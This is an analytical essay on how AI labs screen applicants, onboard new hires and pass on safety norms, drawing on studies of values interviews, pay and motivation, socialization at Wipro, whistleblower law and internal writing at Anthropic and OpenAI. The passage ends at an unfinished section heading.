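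Pelaez's *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, a guide that a coaching company updated in May 2026, describes a 45-minute interview and lists dozens of questions that candidates have reported. It warns against memorized stories and against agreeing with everything the company believes. It advises candidates to show a healthy level of scepticism and to have an uncomfortable ethical dilemma ready, because seeming too perfect can count against them. This is decent advice that could help an honest candidate who gets nervous in interviews, but it also teaches candidates how to seem unrehearsed. Interviewers who like to hear some disagreement with the company will therefore meet more and more candidates who have prepared it in advance.

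Hypothetical sacrifices are the easiest thing to fake, because an uncommitted candidate can promise one as easily as a committed candidate can. The question about the stock going to zero may therefore be more useful for informing candidates than for screening them. Someone who would be miserable if that happened learns before signing that the company claims it would be willing to cause it, and may decide to work elsewhere. OPM notes that fit measures which let applicants withdraw usually come before the other assessments, so an employer who wanted this effect would ask the question early.

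Defenders of values interviews reasonably reply that interviewers can ask about the past and keep asking follow-up questions. A candidate who really did delay a product over a safety concern can answer from memory, while one who made it up has to invent consistent details on the spot and may well slip.

The research partly supports this reply. Sackett and colleagues conclude that hiring methods tend to work better when they sample the behaviour the job requires, for example with "tell me about a time when" questions. But they also note that people can improve with practice on many of the best-performing methods. Julia Levashina and Michael Campion tested faking in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007). In their experiment, questions about past behaviour were more resistant to faking than hypothetical ones, as the reply predicts. However, follow-up questions increased faking,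 possibly because they show the candidate what the interviewer wants to hear. Pelaez's guide tells candidates to listen to the wording of follow-ups, which often hints at the skill the interviewer is looking for.

That result is a reason to ask follow-up questions whose answers someone could check and that don't hint at the right answer, such as who else was there. When the Mexican government assessed applicants for a public service job, it asked them to sign an honour code and give contact details for past employers. The economists who studied the recruitment drive thought the possibility of a phone call would help keep applicants honest, and they saw no sign of widespread misreporting.

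Time also limits what an interview can detect. The guide sorts the reported questions into five kinds, and an interviewer who covered them all in 45 minutes could spend only nine minutes on each. It would probably be better to drop four kinds and spend most of the interview on one real event.

A lab could also observe candidates' conduct directly. It could give them safety test results in which half the questions are cut off, ask them to summarize the results for a launch meeting, and see who mentions the problem. This would at least show whether a candidate notices such problems and reports them to a stranger, but not whether she would still report them if her colleagues had to work the weekend as a result. The exercise would also stop working soon after a coaching company described it in a guide.

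### The same interview with different applicants

A values interview can let in a growing share of uncommitted people even if the interview itself gets no worse. Suppose it passes 80% of committed candidates and 30% of the others. (These numbers are invented, since no lab has published its own.) The share of uncommitted people among those who pass then depends on the base rate, the share of applicants who are committed before any screening.

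| Per 1,000 applicants | If 60% are committed | If 15% are committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed applicants | 600 | 150 |
| Committed applicants who pass | 480 | 120 |
| Other applicants who pass | 120 | 255 |
| Share of those passed who are committed | 80% | 32% |

The interviewers are equally skilled in both columns, so a pass always multiplies the odds that a candidate is committed by 80/30, or about 2.7. When 60% of applicants are committed, the odds rise from 3 to 2 in favour to 4 to 1. When only 15% are committed, the odds rise from about 1 to 6 to about 1 to 2. A new hire in the second case is still more likely than not to be uncommitted, even though she passed the same interview as colleagues hired earlier.

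Fame and high pay can move a lab from the first column towards the second, because they attract people who would apply to any famous company with valuable shares. Those people also have good reason to pay for coaching. If coaching raised the pass rate of uncommitted applicants from 30% to 50%, then with a base rate of 15%, only 22% of those who passed would be committed. Dario Amodei's reported doubts about why newer employees are joining are in effect a worry that Anthropic's base rate has fallen. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has, or by how much.

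Fame also attracts committed people, so a lab may have more of them to choose from even as their share of applicants falls. For example, if applications rise from 1,000 to 20,000 while the committed share falls from 60% to 15%, the number of committed applicants rises from 600 to 3,000. With so many applicants, the lab can be much stricter about whom it hires.

With the lower base rate, the interview would have to pass only 3.5% of uncommitted candidates, instead of 30%, for 80% of those who pass to be committed again. It would also have to do this without rejecting any more of the committed candidates. The lab could instead hold three interviews of the original accuracy and require a pass in each. If the results were independent, 77% of those who passed would be committed, but the lab would have turned away almost half of the committed applicants. The results wouldn't be independent, though,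 because a candidate who has rehearsed a good story for the first interviewer can tell it again to the other two.

### Pay as a screen

Pay affects the applicant pool before any interviews take place. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), by the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, explains why this matters for organizations with a mission. In its model, workers who believe in their employer's mission value its success apart from the money they earn, so they work hard for smaller bonuses.

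Suppose a project is worth $80,000 to an employer if it succeeds, and the worker gets a bonus only if it does. Each $1,000 of bonus makes the worker try harder, which raises the chance of success by one percentage point. If the worker cares only about money, the most profitable bonus for the employer is $40,000, which gives the project a 40% chance of success. A second worker believes in the mission so strongly that success is worth $40,000 to her on top of any bonus. The employer's best bonus for her is only $20,000, and the chance of success is 60%. The employer expects to make $36,000 from her, compared with $16,000 from the first worker.

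Employers and workers therefore both have a reason to look for a match with the employer's particular mission. A programmer who passionately believes everyone should be free to download the most powerful AI models is highly motivated, but not by Anthropic's mission.

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see which workers are motivated. Real employers can't, and some have hoped that low pay would screen out people who don't care about the mission, because those people would take better-paid jobs. If that is right, raising pay lowers the share of motivated applicants. Three field experiments tested this idea, with different results.

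*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied the Mexican recruitment drive mentioned above, which sought 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The programme advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in some randomly chosen places and at 3,750 pesos in others. Applicants then took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and higher previous earnings. They also scored slightly higher on public service motivation, by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomized trials.

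In Dal Bó and colleagues' model of how this could happen, people apply if the wage plus the value they place on public service is at least as much as they could get elsewhere. Someone who could earn 14 elsewhere and values public service at 3 would apply for a wage of 12 but not 10. If the most motivated people also tend to have the best alternatives, low pay keeps them out and higher pay brings them in. If motivation and alternatives are unrelated, higher pay mostly adds people who care less, such as someone who could earn 11.5 elsewhere and places no value on public service.

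The Mexican result has two weaknesses as evidence for labs. The applicants rated their own motivation, and those who had seen the higher wage had more reason to exaggerate it, although the study found no sign that they did. The study also didn't follow the recruits to see how well they worked.

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, did follow them and found the opposite. BRAC, a large non-governmental organization, was recruiting women in rural Uganda as part-time health promoters, who visit households, give health advice and sell basic medical goods. Promoters' earnings varied widely. Leaflets in some villages advertised earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), those in others up to 30,000, and those in others at least 7,000. The high figure attracted more applicants but put off women who had volunteered in health care. After two years, promoters recruited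 with the high figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those recruited with the low one, and they had done fewer pre- and postnatal checks, which were among their main duties. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that, as a result, BRAC now plays down the money when it recruits.

Deserranno's explanation is that the women knew little about the job, so they took the high pay figure as a sign that it was mainly about making money. The high pay therefore drove away people BRAC would have wanted, which is a different problem from the usual worry that it attracts greedy applicants.

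The experiment in Zambia partly reconciles the other two. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports on a nationwide recruitment drive for a new health care position. The recruitment materials stressed benefits to the community in some districts and career opportunities in others (described in an earlier version of the study, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*). As in Uganda, the career message attracted applicants who were less prosocial (less concerned with helping others) on average. But this was only true of the less talented ones, who didn't get the job. The extra applicants who did get it were more talented than the people they displaced and just as prosocial. They also did better work, and health in their areas improved, with a 25% fall in child malnutrition.

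So a worse applicant pool doesn't have to lead to worse hires, as long as the employer picks well from it. In Uganda, BRAC had only two or three applicants for each vacancy, so it couldn't be very selective.

### What this implies for Anthropic

No experiment has tested sums close to those at Anthropic. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held stakes worth an average of more than $40 million at the offer price, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). The highest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was about $59 a month. Nobody knows whether the findings about a 33% raise for Mexican community workers also apply to stakes as large as Anthropic's.

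The average is also a poor guide to what a new recruit can expect. An estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, held more than $100 million each, while someone who joined in the autumn presumably held far less. People who join now receive shares that have already risen enormously in value. But applicants may be drawn by stories about early employees, much as the Ugandan women responded to an earnings figure that few promoters reached.

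Of the three experiments, the Zambian one seems to fit Anthropic best. The company has a great many applicants and can choose those who are both able and committed, if it can identify them. In Zambia, the talented applicants happened to be as prosocial as the rest, so recruiters could select for talent alone. There is no evidence that talent and commitment to safety go together among programmers. If they don't, a lab that selects hard for talent will get hires who are only as committed as the applicant pool, and it has to rely on the culture interview to find the more committed ones.

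The Ugandan mechanism is probably weaker at a company whose purpose is well known. A researcher who has followed AI safety for years won't decide that Anthropic is only about money because its employees are rich, but outsiders who have read mainly about the share sale might, and the pharmacist could be one of them. The Mexican model is a reason not to use low pay as a screen. Leading AI researchers have very good alternatives, and a lab that paid badly would lose many who care about safety along with those who don't.

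A large equity stake can also change how people act after they join. The engineer would have more to lose from a quarrel with the launch lead if she had shares she hadn't yet earned the right to keep, as she might. A colleague with $40 million in shares that he is free to sell could send the same message without worrying about his job. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and a culture interview held years earlier won't have measured either.

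### Pledges and fixed offers

A pledge to give away shares looks like a better test than a hypothetical question, because it can cost the candidate money. Before Vendrov joined Anthropic, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He said yes, but he wasn't sure whether the offer depended on his answer.

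A signal of commitment separates people only if sending it is a bigger sacrifice for the uncommitted than for the committed. A binding pledge to give away two-thirds of one's money does this rather well, because someone who already meant to give that much away loses nothing by it, while someone who wanted to spend the money on themselves loses two-thirds of it. If nobody enforces the pledge, it is just another promise. And if candidates suspect that they will lose the job by refusing, nearly all will agree, and the lab won't learn who would have volunteered.

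Pledges to donate a percentage also become a weaker test as the shares rise in value. Someone who gives away two-thirds of $40 million donates a great deal but keeps more than $13 million, which most people who care only about money would happily accept. Mills reports that Dario Amodei has repeatedly pledged to donate 80% of his wealth. Fore puts that wealth above $25 billion, so Amodei would keep about $5 billion. Both pledges are still generous, and the donations could do enormous good. But a lab can't tell from such a pledge how someone would react to losing everything, which is what its interviewers reportedly ask about.

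Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay can also be a costly signal, but only for candidates who turn down a better offer, such as an engineer who joins for a million dollars less than a rival offered. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, in the hope that the rivals will copy it. The reason they give is weak evidence of their motives, since their new chief executive has asked them to give it. The size of the offer they turned down would be much better evidence. In the years when Anthropic's shares were rising fastest, though, joining may have been both the principled choice and the most profitable one, in which case even the rejected offer is very weak evidence.

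These signals all involve money, but following most safety norms requires something else. Vendrov pledged two-thirds of his equity, but within weeks he was suppressing his doubts about the company's research. He found it much harder to keep arguing with colleagues he admired than to give up a possible fortune.

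## Onboarding: what new hires are taught in their first weeks

Onboarding has to work for everyone who passes the interviews. The engineer who will find the truncated test questions starts alongside other new hires. Some care about safety as much as she does, some only seemed to because they had rehearsed their interviews well, and a few are mainly interested in selling their shares. Within a month, the lab may need any one of them to report a broken test.

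Onboarding is meant to give new hires information, skills and a sense of identity. The information includes which rules apply and whom to tell about a problem. The skills include how to run a safety check and how to escalate a finding (take it to someone with more authority). The sense of identity comes from learning who "we" are and what people like us do.

The engineer needs all three. Without the information, she may tell a teammate who has no power to delay the launch. If she can't work out how many questions the bug spoiled, the launch lead can easily dismiss her concern. And if she has come to believe that serious people at the lab don't make a fuss, she may say nothing.

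### What labs disclose

Job advertisements give some of the best public detail on onboarding. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Global Onboarding Program Manager* describes a two-day course run "bi-weekly", presumably every two weeks. The manager leads live sessions, arranges a buddy for each new hire and works with the people who handle onboarding within particular teams. The aim is that every new employee "deeply understands and embodies our mission, culture, and values from day one". The advertisement also mentions the company's approach to AI safety, but most of its language is about identity.

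The manager also helps to measure whether the course works. The early measures are engagement, how much newcomers remember and whether they make connections. The later ones are how many people stay for 30, 60 and 90 days, how soon they become productive and how satisfied their managers are. A quiz on what newcomers remember would show whether they can state a safety norm, but none of these measures would show whether they had acted on one. An engineer who spends her third week investigating truncated questions takes longer to become productive, and her manager may be less satisfied with her, so the course could score worse on both measures because she acted on a safety norm. Anthropic may separately track reports of problems.

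Class size limits what the course can teach. At Anthropic's rate of hiring in 2026, a class every two weeks would have held about 150 newcomers. A class that size can listen to a talk but is too large for everyone to practise a difficult conversation in front of an instructor. Amodei, whose talks and essays also reach newcomers, has said he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture, according to Fortune.

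Public accounts of onboarding at OpenAI differ. *Employee Onboarding Manager, Engineering and Research*, an OpenAI job advertisement, describes creating sessions for "Day 1 and beyond" that fit the company's operating principles and values. The listed duties don't include safety, but this is weak evidence about what newcomers learn, because another team may handle safety training. Another OpenAI advertisement, for a coordinator, mentions groups of newcomers who start together and special tracks for some of them.

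In a post on X around the start of September 2026, Matt Boyle wrote that onboarding at OpenAI basically consisted of logging in to Slack and then to ChatGPT, which could find "the right person for anything". He was impressed that engineers could ship on their first day.

A chatbot may convey information better than a lecture, since a new engineer can ask it whom to contact when she needs to know. OpenAI's staff already use one on the company intranet to make decisions about their health insurance, according to StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo*. But she has to realize that she has a question, and a chatbot can't show her how the launch lead reacts to bad news. Someone who ships code on her first day may also change a product before she has seen any colleague respond to a safety problem.

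Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI for just over a year while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. By the end he was in "the top 30% by tenure", so newcomers who asked a colleague how things were done would often have been asking someone fairly new. French-Owen also found that the company didn't enforce style guides widely, and its code ranged from libraries by Google veterans to throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their doctorates. Newcomers who copied the code around them would have picked up different habits on different teams. French-Owen was only describing code, but the safety habits newcomers picked up could also vary by team.

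None of these accounts describes onboarding at Google DeepMind. New hires there may go through both a general Google induction and one run by the lab.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to provide "a clear notice to all covered employees of their rights and responsibilities" as whistleblowers (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). The law firm Paul Hastings explains in *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer would probably be covered, but a salesperson would not.

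A developer can give notice in one of two ways. It can display the notice permanently in every workplace, "ensuring that any new covered employee receives equivalent notice", and send it periodically to remote staff. Or it can write to every covered employee at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges the notice. Only the rule about displaying the notice mentions new employees. A lab that wrote to everyone in January and hired an engineer in February might claim that it could wait eleven months to tell her, though this would be hard to reconcile with the duty to notify all covered employees.

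The section protects her only if she reports to the authorities, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate. She must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the act's rules on transparency. A formatting bug in one test may not qualify. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the limits on which employees and which disclosures the law covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an older California law protects workers in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. The salesperson therefore has some protection too.

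Large developers must also let covered employees report such dangers anonymously, and must give each employee who reports one a monthly update on the investigation. Monthly updates are far too slow when a launch is two days away.

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures its models need. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that the reporting policy doesn't cover other misconduct, which Anthropic said it handled under policies it had not yet published. A new hire therefore has several channels to tell apart, though for most problems she should probably message the launch lead instead. Onboarding could teach this with half a page that lists whom to tell first about each kind of problem and whom to try next if nobody answers.

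The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for companies that make general-purpose AI models, is broader and looser. It includes a measure to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists of such a culture include staff being comfortable raising concerns and knowing the channels for doing so, and the company informing them of its whistleblower policy every year. It doesn't prescribe any lesson for new hires. The Code is also voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Still, a lab would learn more from surveying recent hires on whether they would feel comfortable raising a concern than from recording who attended the induction.

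### Structured and unstructured starts

Psychologists call socialization "institutionalized" when newcomers go through a common programme away from the job, know what stages lie ahead and have experienced colleagues to support them. *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) gives military basic training and Disney's "Traditions 101" course as examples. Socialization is "individualized" when newcomers start work at once and find their own ways of coping. Anthropic's two-day course is closer to institutionalized socialization, and the start Boyle described is closer to individualized socialization.

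Two reviews published in 2007 pooled the research on these approaches. In *Newcomer Adjustment During Organizational Socialization*, Bauer and colleagues combined 70 samples of newcomers. Those who went through institutionalized socialization generally had a clearer idea of their role, more confidence in doing it and more acceptance from colleagues. Newcomers with these advantages tended to be more satisfied and perform better, and were more likely to stay.

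Saks and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Socialization Tactics and Newcomer Adjustment*. It was strongest for the social parts of the programme, where newcomers had experienced role models and were supported for who they already were. They also found that newcomers who went through institutionalized socialization were more inclined to accept their role as they found it, as in Ashforth and Saks' survey of business graduates.

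An engineer who knows that checking logs is her job, and who feels accepted by her team, should find it easier to report the bug, though she may later find it harder to challenge the test itself. But the evidence is correlational, and companies that run careful programmes may just be better places to work.

Cable and colleagues also objected that the questionnaire most researchers used treated individualized socialization as the absence of any programme, so the studies compared structure with neglect. They wanted to know what would happen if an employer ran a structured programme focused on the newcomer.

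### One hour at Wipro

They tried it at Wipro, an Indian company whose call-centre agents help other firms' customers buy airline tickets or set up printers. Indian call centres were losing 50 to 70 percent of their staff each year. Wipro's new hires started in groups of 15 to 25. After an orientation day, they spent two weeks on spoken English, about six weeks learning a client's procedures and another six taking supervised calls.

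The researchers changed one hour of the first day for some of the batches that joined between November 2010 and January 2011. In one version, a senior leader spoke about how working at Wipro would let newcomers express themselves. The newcomers then ranked objects by how useful each would be in a life raft, and wrote about what was unique about them, when they had been at their best and how they could repeat that in this job. Finally, they introduced their best selves to the group and received sweatshirts and badges with their own names.

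In the other version, a senior leader and then a star performer spoke about Wipro's values and why it was an outstanding organization. The newcomers wrote about what made them proud to join, discussed their answers, and received sweatshirts and badges with the company's name on them. A control group had only the usual orientation, which was mainly about skills. (The researchers also tested a session on team identity but left it out of the main comparison.)

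By the end of May 2011, many had left:

| First-day session | Newcomers | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| About the newcomer | 96 | 41% |
| About the company | 101 | 51% |
| Usual orientation only | 408 | 60% |

These percentages are calculated from the group comparisons that Cable and colleagues report and their overall figure of about 55% of agents leaving. After they adjusted for age, experience, sex, location and client, the risk of leaving at any given time was 91% higher after the company session than after the session about the newcomer, and 116% higher after the usual orientation. The difference between the company session and the usual orientation was small enough to be due to chance.

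Wipro supplied customer ratings for only one client, covering 97 agents with an average score of 61%. After similar adjustments, agents who had the usual orientation scored about ten percentage points lower than those who had the session about themselves. Agents who had the session about the company scored about six points lower than those who had the session about themselves, but that gap could also be due to chance.

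These are large effects for one hour and two sweatshirts, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers assigned whole batches of newcomers, not individuals, so the 96 people in the most successful group probably came from only four to six batches. One good trainer or one friendly batch could account for a fair part of the difference. The leaders also spoke without a script.

The paper's second study, a laboratory experiment with 175 students, gave similar results, but Francesca Gino led the collection of its data and her two co-authors did not have them, Cable wrote on Many Co-Authors' *Breaking Them In Or Eliciting Their Best?* (2023), a page where her colleagues explained who had handled the data. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct. Bradley Staats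 led the fieldwork at Wipro, and he and Cable hold those data and have reproduced the results, but an agreement with the company prevents them from publishing the data. It is best to set the laboratory study aside and treat the Wipro result as one promising experiment that outsiders can't check.

### Whose identity to stress

The aims in Anthropic's advertisement are closer to those of Wipro's session about the company than to those of its session about the newcomer. If the Wipro result also held at AI labs, a lab that spent the first morning on its mission would gain little over ordinary skills training, and would do better to ask newcomers what they were like at their best.

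Suppose the engineer tells her group that she once found an error in a public dataset and pestered its owners for a month until they fixed it. Her new colleagues now expect her to notice errors, and when she reports the truncated questions she is living up to how she introduced herself. But someone else's best self might be a person who calms arguments or always ships on time, so the lab still has to tell everyone that a broken test stops a launch.

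Cable and colleagues doubted how far the finding would extend to jobs that need high reliability, such as surgery or work on an aircraft carrier. They also expected the two approaches to have more similar effects on people who already share the organization's values, and an effective mission screen would select those people. They thought that people encouraged to use their own perspective would suppress fewer of their ideas, but they didn't test this. The experiment measured departures and customer ratings.

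### Lecturing and rehearsing

Research on workplace safety training is more useful for teaching people what to do when something goes wrong, which neither hour at Wipro covered. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies covering about 21,000 workers and ranked training methods by how much the trainees took part. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least engaging, and methods in which people watch the right behaviour and then practise it were the most engaging. The more people took part, the more they learned, and the more accidents, illnesses and injuries fell. Even the least engaging methods improved how people behaved at work.

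Robson and colleagues set a stricter standard of evidence in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Training* (2012), using only randomized trials, of which they found 22. The trials gave strong evidence that training changes behaviour, but not enough to say that it reduces injuries and illness. Injuries are rare and have many causes, so a trial can easily miss a real effect. It would be even harder for a lab to show that its training had prevented a catastrophe, but it could check whether new hires report broken tests.

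A founder might spend an hour of the first week explaining to 150 new hires why the company exists and telling them that anyone may stop a launch. Nearly all of them could repeat the main point afterwards, and some would remember it for years.

In the other, newcomers work in groups of five with an instructor, who gives them the results of an invented safety test. The test has 400 dangerous requests, and a model passes if it refuses at least 95% of them. This model refused 388, or 97%. The newcomers read the logs and find that a bug cut 200 of the requests short and the model refused all of those fragments. It refused only 188 of the 200 intact requests, or 94%, so it should have failed.

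One of the new hires then has to write to the launch lead, saying what she found, how sure she is and what she wants to happen. The instructor plays the launch lead and replies that it's probably fine and can wait until after Thursday. She has to decide what to say next, and whom to contact if that doesn't work. Then they swap roles, and she practises thanking the person who sent her a report that turns out to be a false alarm.

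The hour covers all three jobs of onboarding. She learns whom to tell, practises finding and describing the fault, and sees how people at this company respond to bad news. It also takes much more staff time, because 150 newcomers in groups of five need 30 hours from instructors instead of one hour from a founder. Nobody loses a weekend in an exercise, so it can't show how she would act under real pressure. It would help if people who lead launches played the part, since the newcomers would then see how those people react.

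Six weeks later, the lab could slip a truncated test into ordinary work and count how many newcomers report it. It would have to tell them in their first week that it runs such checks, and it should run them rarely, because people may otherwise assume that every fault they find is a drill.

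## Internal writing as a carrier of norms

An old Slack post can teach a new engineer more than a rule does, because she can see how people reacted. Suppose she finds half the questions missing from a safety test. She can ask her teammates, but many of them also arrived this year, so she searches the company's Slack as well. She finds a post from two years ago in which a launch lead explained why he held back a model for nine days over a faulty test. The first of its forty replies thanks the colleague who found the fault.

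Spoken messages change as people repeat them. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that speaking directly to staff has a value that is hard to get when a message goes down a chain "six levels deep". If each of six managers accurately passed on 90% of what they heard (an invented figure), only about 53% would reach the bottom. A written post reaches everyone in the same words and preserves the reasons for a decision. An engineer who has heard only that the lab once delayed a launch can't tell whether her own case is similar. With a post that describes the fault behind the delay, she can compare the two, even after the launch lead has left the company.

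Internal posts can't pass norms on to new hires who don't read them. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told Salesforce, which owns Slack, that Slack was the company's "source of truth" as it grew from a couple of hundred people to 1,600. New hires who have never used Slack get a crash course. But Jensen also spoke of a thousand channels, which staff keep up with by having Claude summarize them. People who rely on summaries don't all read the same words, and a summary can easily leave out the reasons for a decision.

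Labs have at least three kinds of writing that can teach norms. Founding texts set out the organization's promises, so a newcomer can quote them to her boss. Leaders also write about how they interpret events as they happen. This commentary is more up to date, but she can't hold a chief executive to a passing remark on Slack the way she could to a founding text. Notes that staff write for one another have the least authority, though she may learn the most from them about how people actually work.

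### Anthropic's memos, talks and notebooks

Visitors to Anthropic's headquarters receive a printed copy of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay that Amodei wrote in 2024 about the good that AI could do. Meyer compares the printed book's size to the pocket Bibles that street preachers hand out. In a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei says he wanted the first to give people something inspiring to fight for, then discusses AI's dangers and warns against quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He wrote both essays for the public, but recruits who read them learn before their first day what the chief executive hopes for and fears.

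Every two weeks, Amodei gives an hour-long talk for all staff, who call these talks Dario Vision Quests. He brings a document of three or four pages, covers three or four topics such as new models, products, the industry and geopolitics, and then takes questions. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or by video.

He also has a Slack channel where he posts his thoughts and answers concerns that staff have raised, including in internal surveys. He said he wouldn't call these posts essays, but employees describe long posts that draw equally long replies, according to Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly*. The exchanges form a running archive of the company's debates. The replies may be the most useful part for a newcomer, since they show which objections people made and how he answered them.

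Amodei says he spends a third to 40% of his time on culture, including writing and speaking. If he works sixty hours a week, 40% is 24 hours, or about 35 seconds a week for each of the 2,500 people Anthropic then employed. This helps to explain why he writes and speaks so much. As he told Patel, a leader can't explain the company's values to that many people one by one. Even this much attention from one person may not be enough to hold together a much larger company.

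He tries to avoid what he calls "corpo speak", the defensive language companies use in public because some listeners will interpret them in bad faith. He thinks he can be "entirely unfiltered" among people he trusts, and he wants a reputation for telling staff the truth and acknowledging problems. This could matter a great deal for safety norms, because an engineer who reads the chief executive's plain account of a launch that went badly has reason to think she can be plain about a broken test, whereas if his posts read like press releases, she may conclude that people soften bad news before reporting it to their managers.

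However, this is Amodei's own description of his style, and a leader's candour doesn't always make employees more candid. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, compares his style with the "radical transparency" that Ray Dalio championed at the investment firm Bridgewater, which some critics thought could make employees more closed off.

Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, told Lenny's Newsletter that everyone at the company has a "notebook", a Slack channel that works like a personal Twitter feed. People post what they are working on, what they think and sometimes something provocative. A salesperson can follow the notebooks of researchers she has never met.

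Avasare sees notebooks as a way for leaders to spread their beliefs and prevent drift when many people are joining. He gave an example from his own team, which works to increase the number of customers. He had recently posted about the importance of being comfortable with forgoing revenue, and the new engineers who read the post realized that the company worked differently from what they were used to. This message is close to a safety norm, and it reached people whose experiments can raise revenue. But Avasare was describing the effect of his own post. An account from an engineer who had dropped a profitable experiment because of it would be more persuasive.

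Avasare said that Anthropic's HR team has marked certain onboarding documents with a request to check with a named person before editing, because Claude relies on them. A new hire who asks Claude how things are done may therefore get an answer based on a few of these pages. An error in one of them would reach many people who never opened it.

### OpenAI's Charter and Google's principles

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It promised to spread the benefits of artificial general intelligence widely and to do the research needed to make it safe. Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building such a system first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

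OpenAI also tied its pay levels to the Charter. Karen Hao (2020), in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, reported that the company expected staff at one level to understand and internalize the Charter, and staff at a higher level to hold others accountable for upholding it. Under such a system, managers can't ignore the Charter entirely, but staff also have a reason to be seen quoting it.

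Former OpenAI employees have quoted the company's Charter against it. In April 2025, twelve of them submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to loosen its non-profit's control. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, argued that the Charter had been a smoke screen for attracting and keeping idealistic staff. Even if he is right, he could hold OpenAI to a written text far more easily than to a founder's spoken assurances.

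Both sides of a dispute can also appeal to the same general language. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. They complained that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The directors could well believe this if they took a duty to humanity literally, but it could seem absurd to staff who thought OpenAI was humanity's best chance.

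By 2026 the Charter had little visible effect on OpenAI's conduct. The company has never announced that a rival met the condition for help, although Anthropic would presumably say it qualifies. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close enough and has good enough values. Its directors took on legal duties when it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but those duties come from its corporate documents and its commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, not from the Charter. If Miles Brundage is right that OpenAI has hired many people who don't know its mission, those people are unlikely to have internalized the Charter.

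Staff at Google DeepMind have used a founding text in a similar way. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 that cited the principles and urged the company to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance, so employees can no longer cite them as current policy. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and a colleague wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it.

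### Sounding like a colleague

Newcomers who read all this pick up a vocabulary, and the way people write correlates with how well they fit in. Sameer Srivastava, Amir Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, analysed 10.24 million internal emails from 601 employees of a mid-sized American technology firm. A program sorted words into dozens of categories, such as pronouns, swear words and emotion words. For each month, the researchers compared the mix of categories in the emails a person sent with the mix in those they received from colleagues. Someone who swore and wrote "we" about as often as their correspondents would score high on similarity.

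People whose language matched their colleagues' tended to do better at the firm. The firm was less likely to dismiss newcomers who adapted quickly, though they were no less likely to quit. People who had adapted but later drifted away from their colleagues' language were more likely to quit.

A lab could run a similar program on its Slack messages to get a fair idea of who was settling in, but not of who would delay a launch over a safety concern. The researchers measured writing style, not beliefs or behavior, and someone who wants to be promoted has good reason to copy the style. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit* (Lu, Chatman, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2024) combined emails with surveys and found that employees whose language fitted in tended to read the culture accurately. Whether they shared its values had more to do with whether they stayed than with how they wrote.

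People can use the language of a norm to argue against following it. When the engineer reports the truncated questions, the launch lead, who may have read all the essays, might reply that the lab has to be at the frontier to make AI safe, that every week of delay helps less careful rivals, and that the bug can therefore wait until after Thursday.

The email measure also compares people with their current colleagues. If a veteran kept writing as everyone did in 2022 while the rest of the company changed, she would appear to be losing touch with the culture, even though she might remember it best.

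### When the text changes

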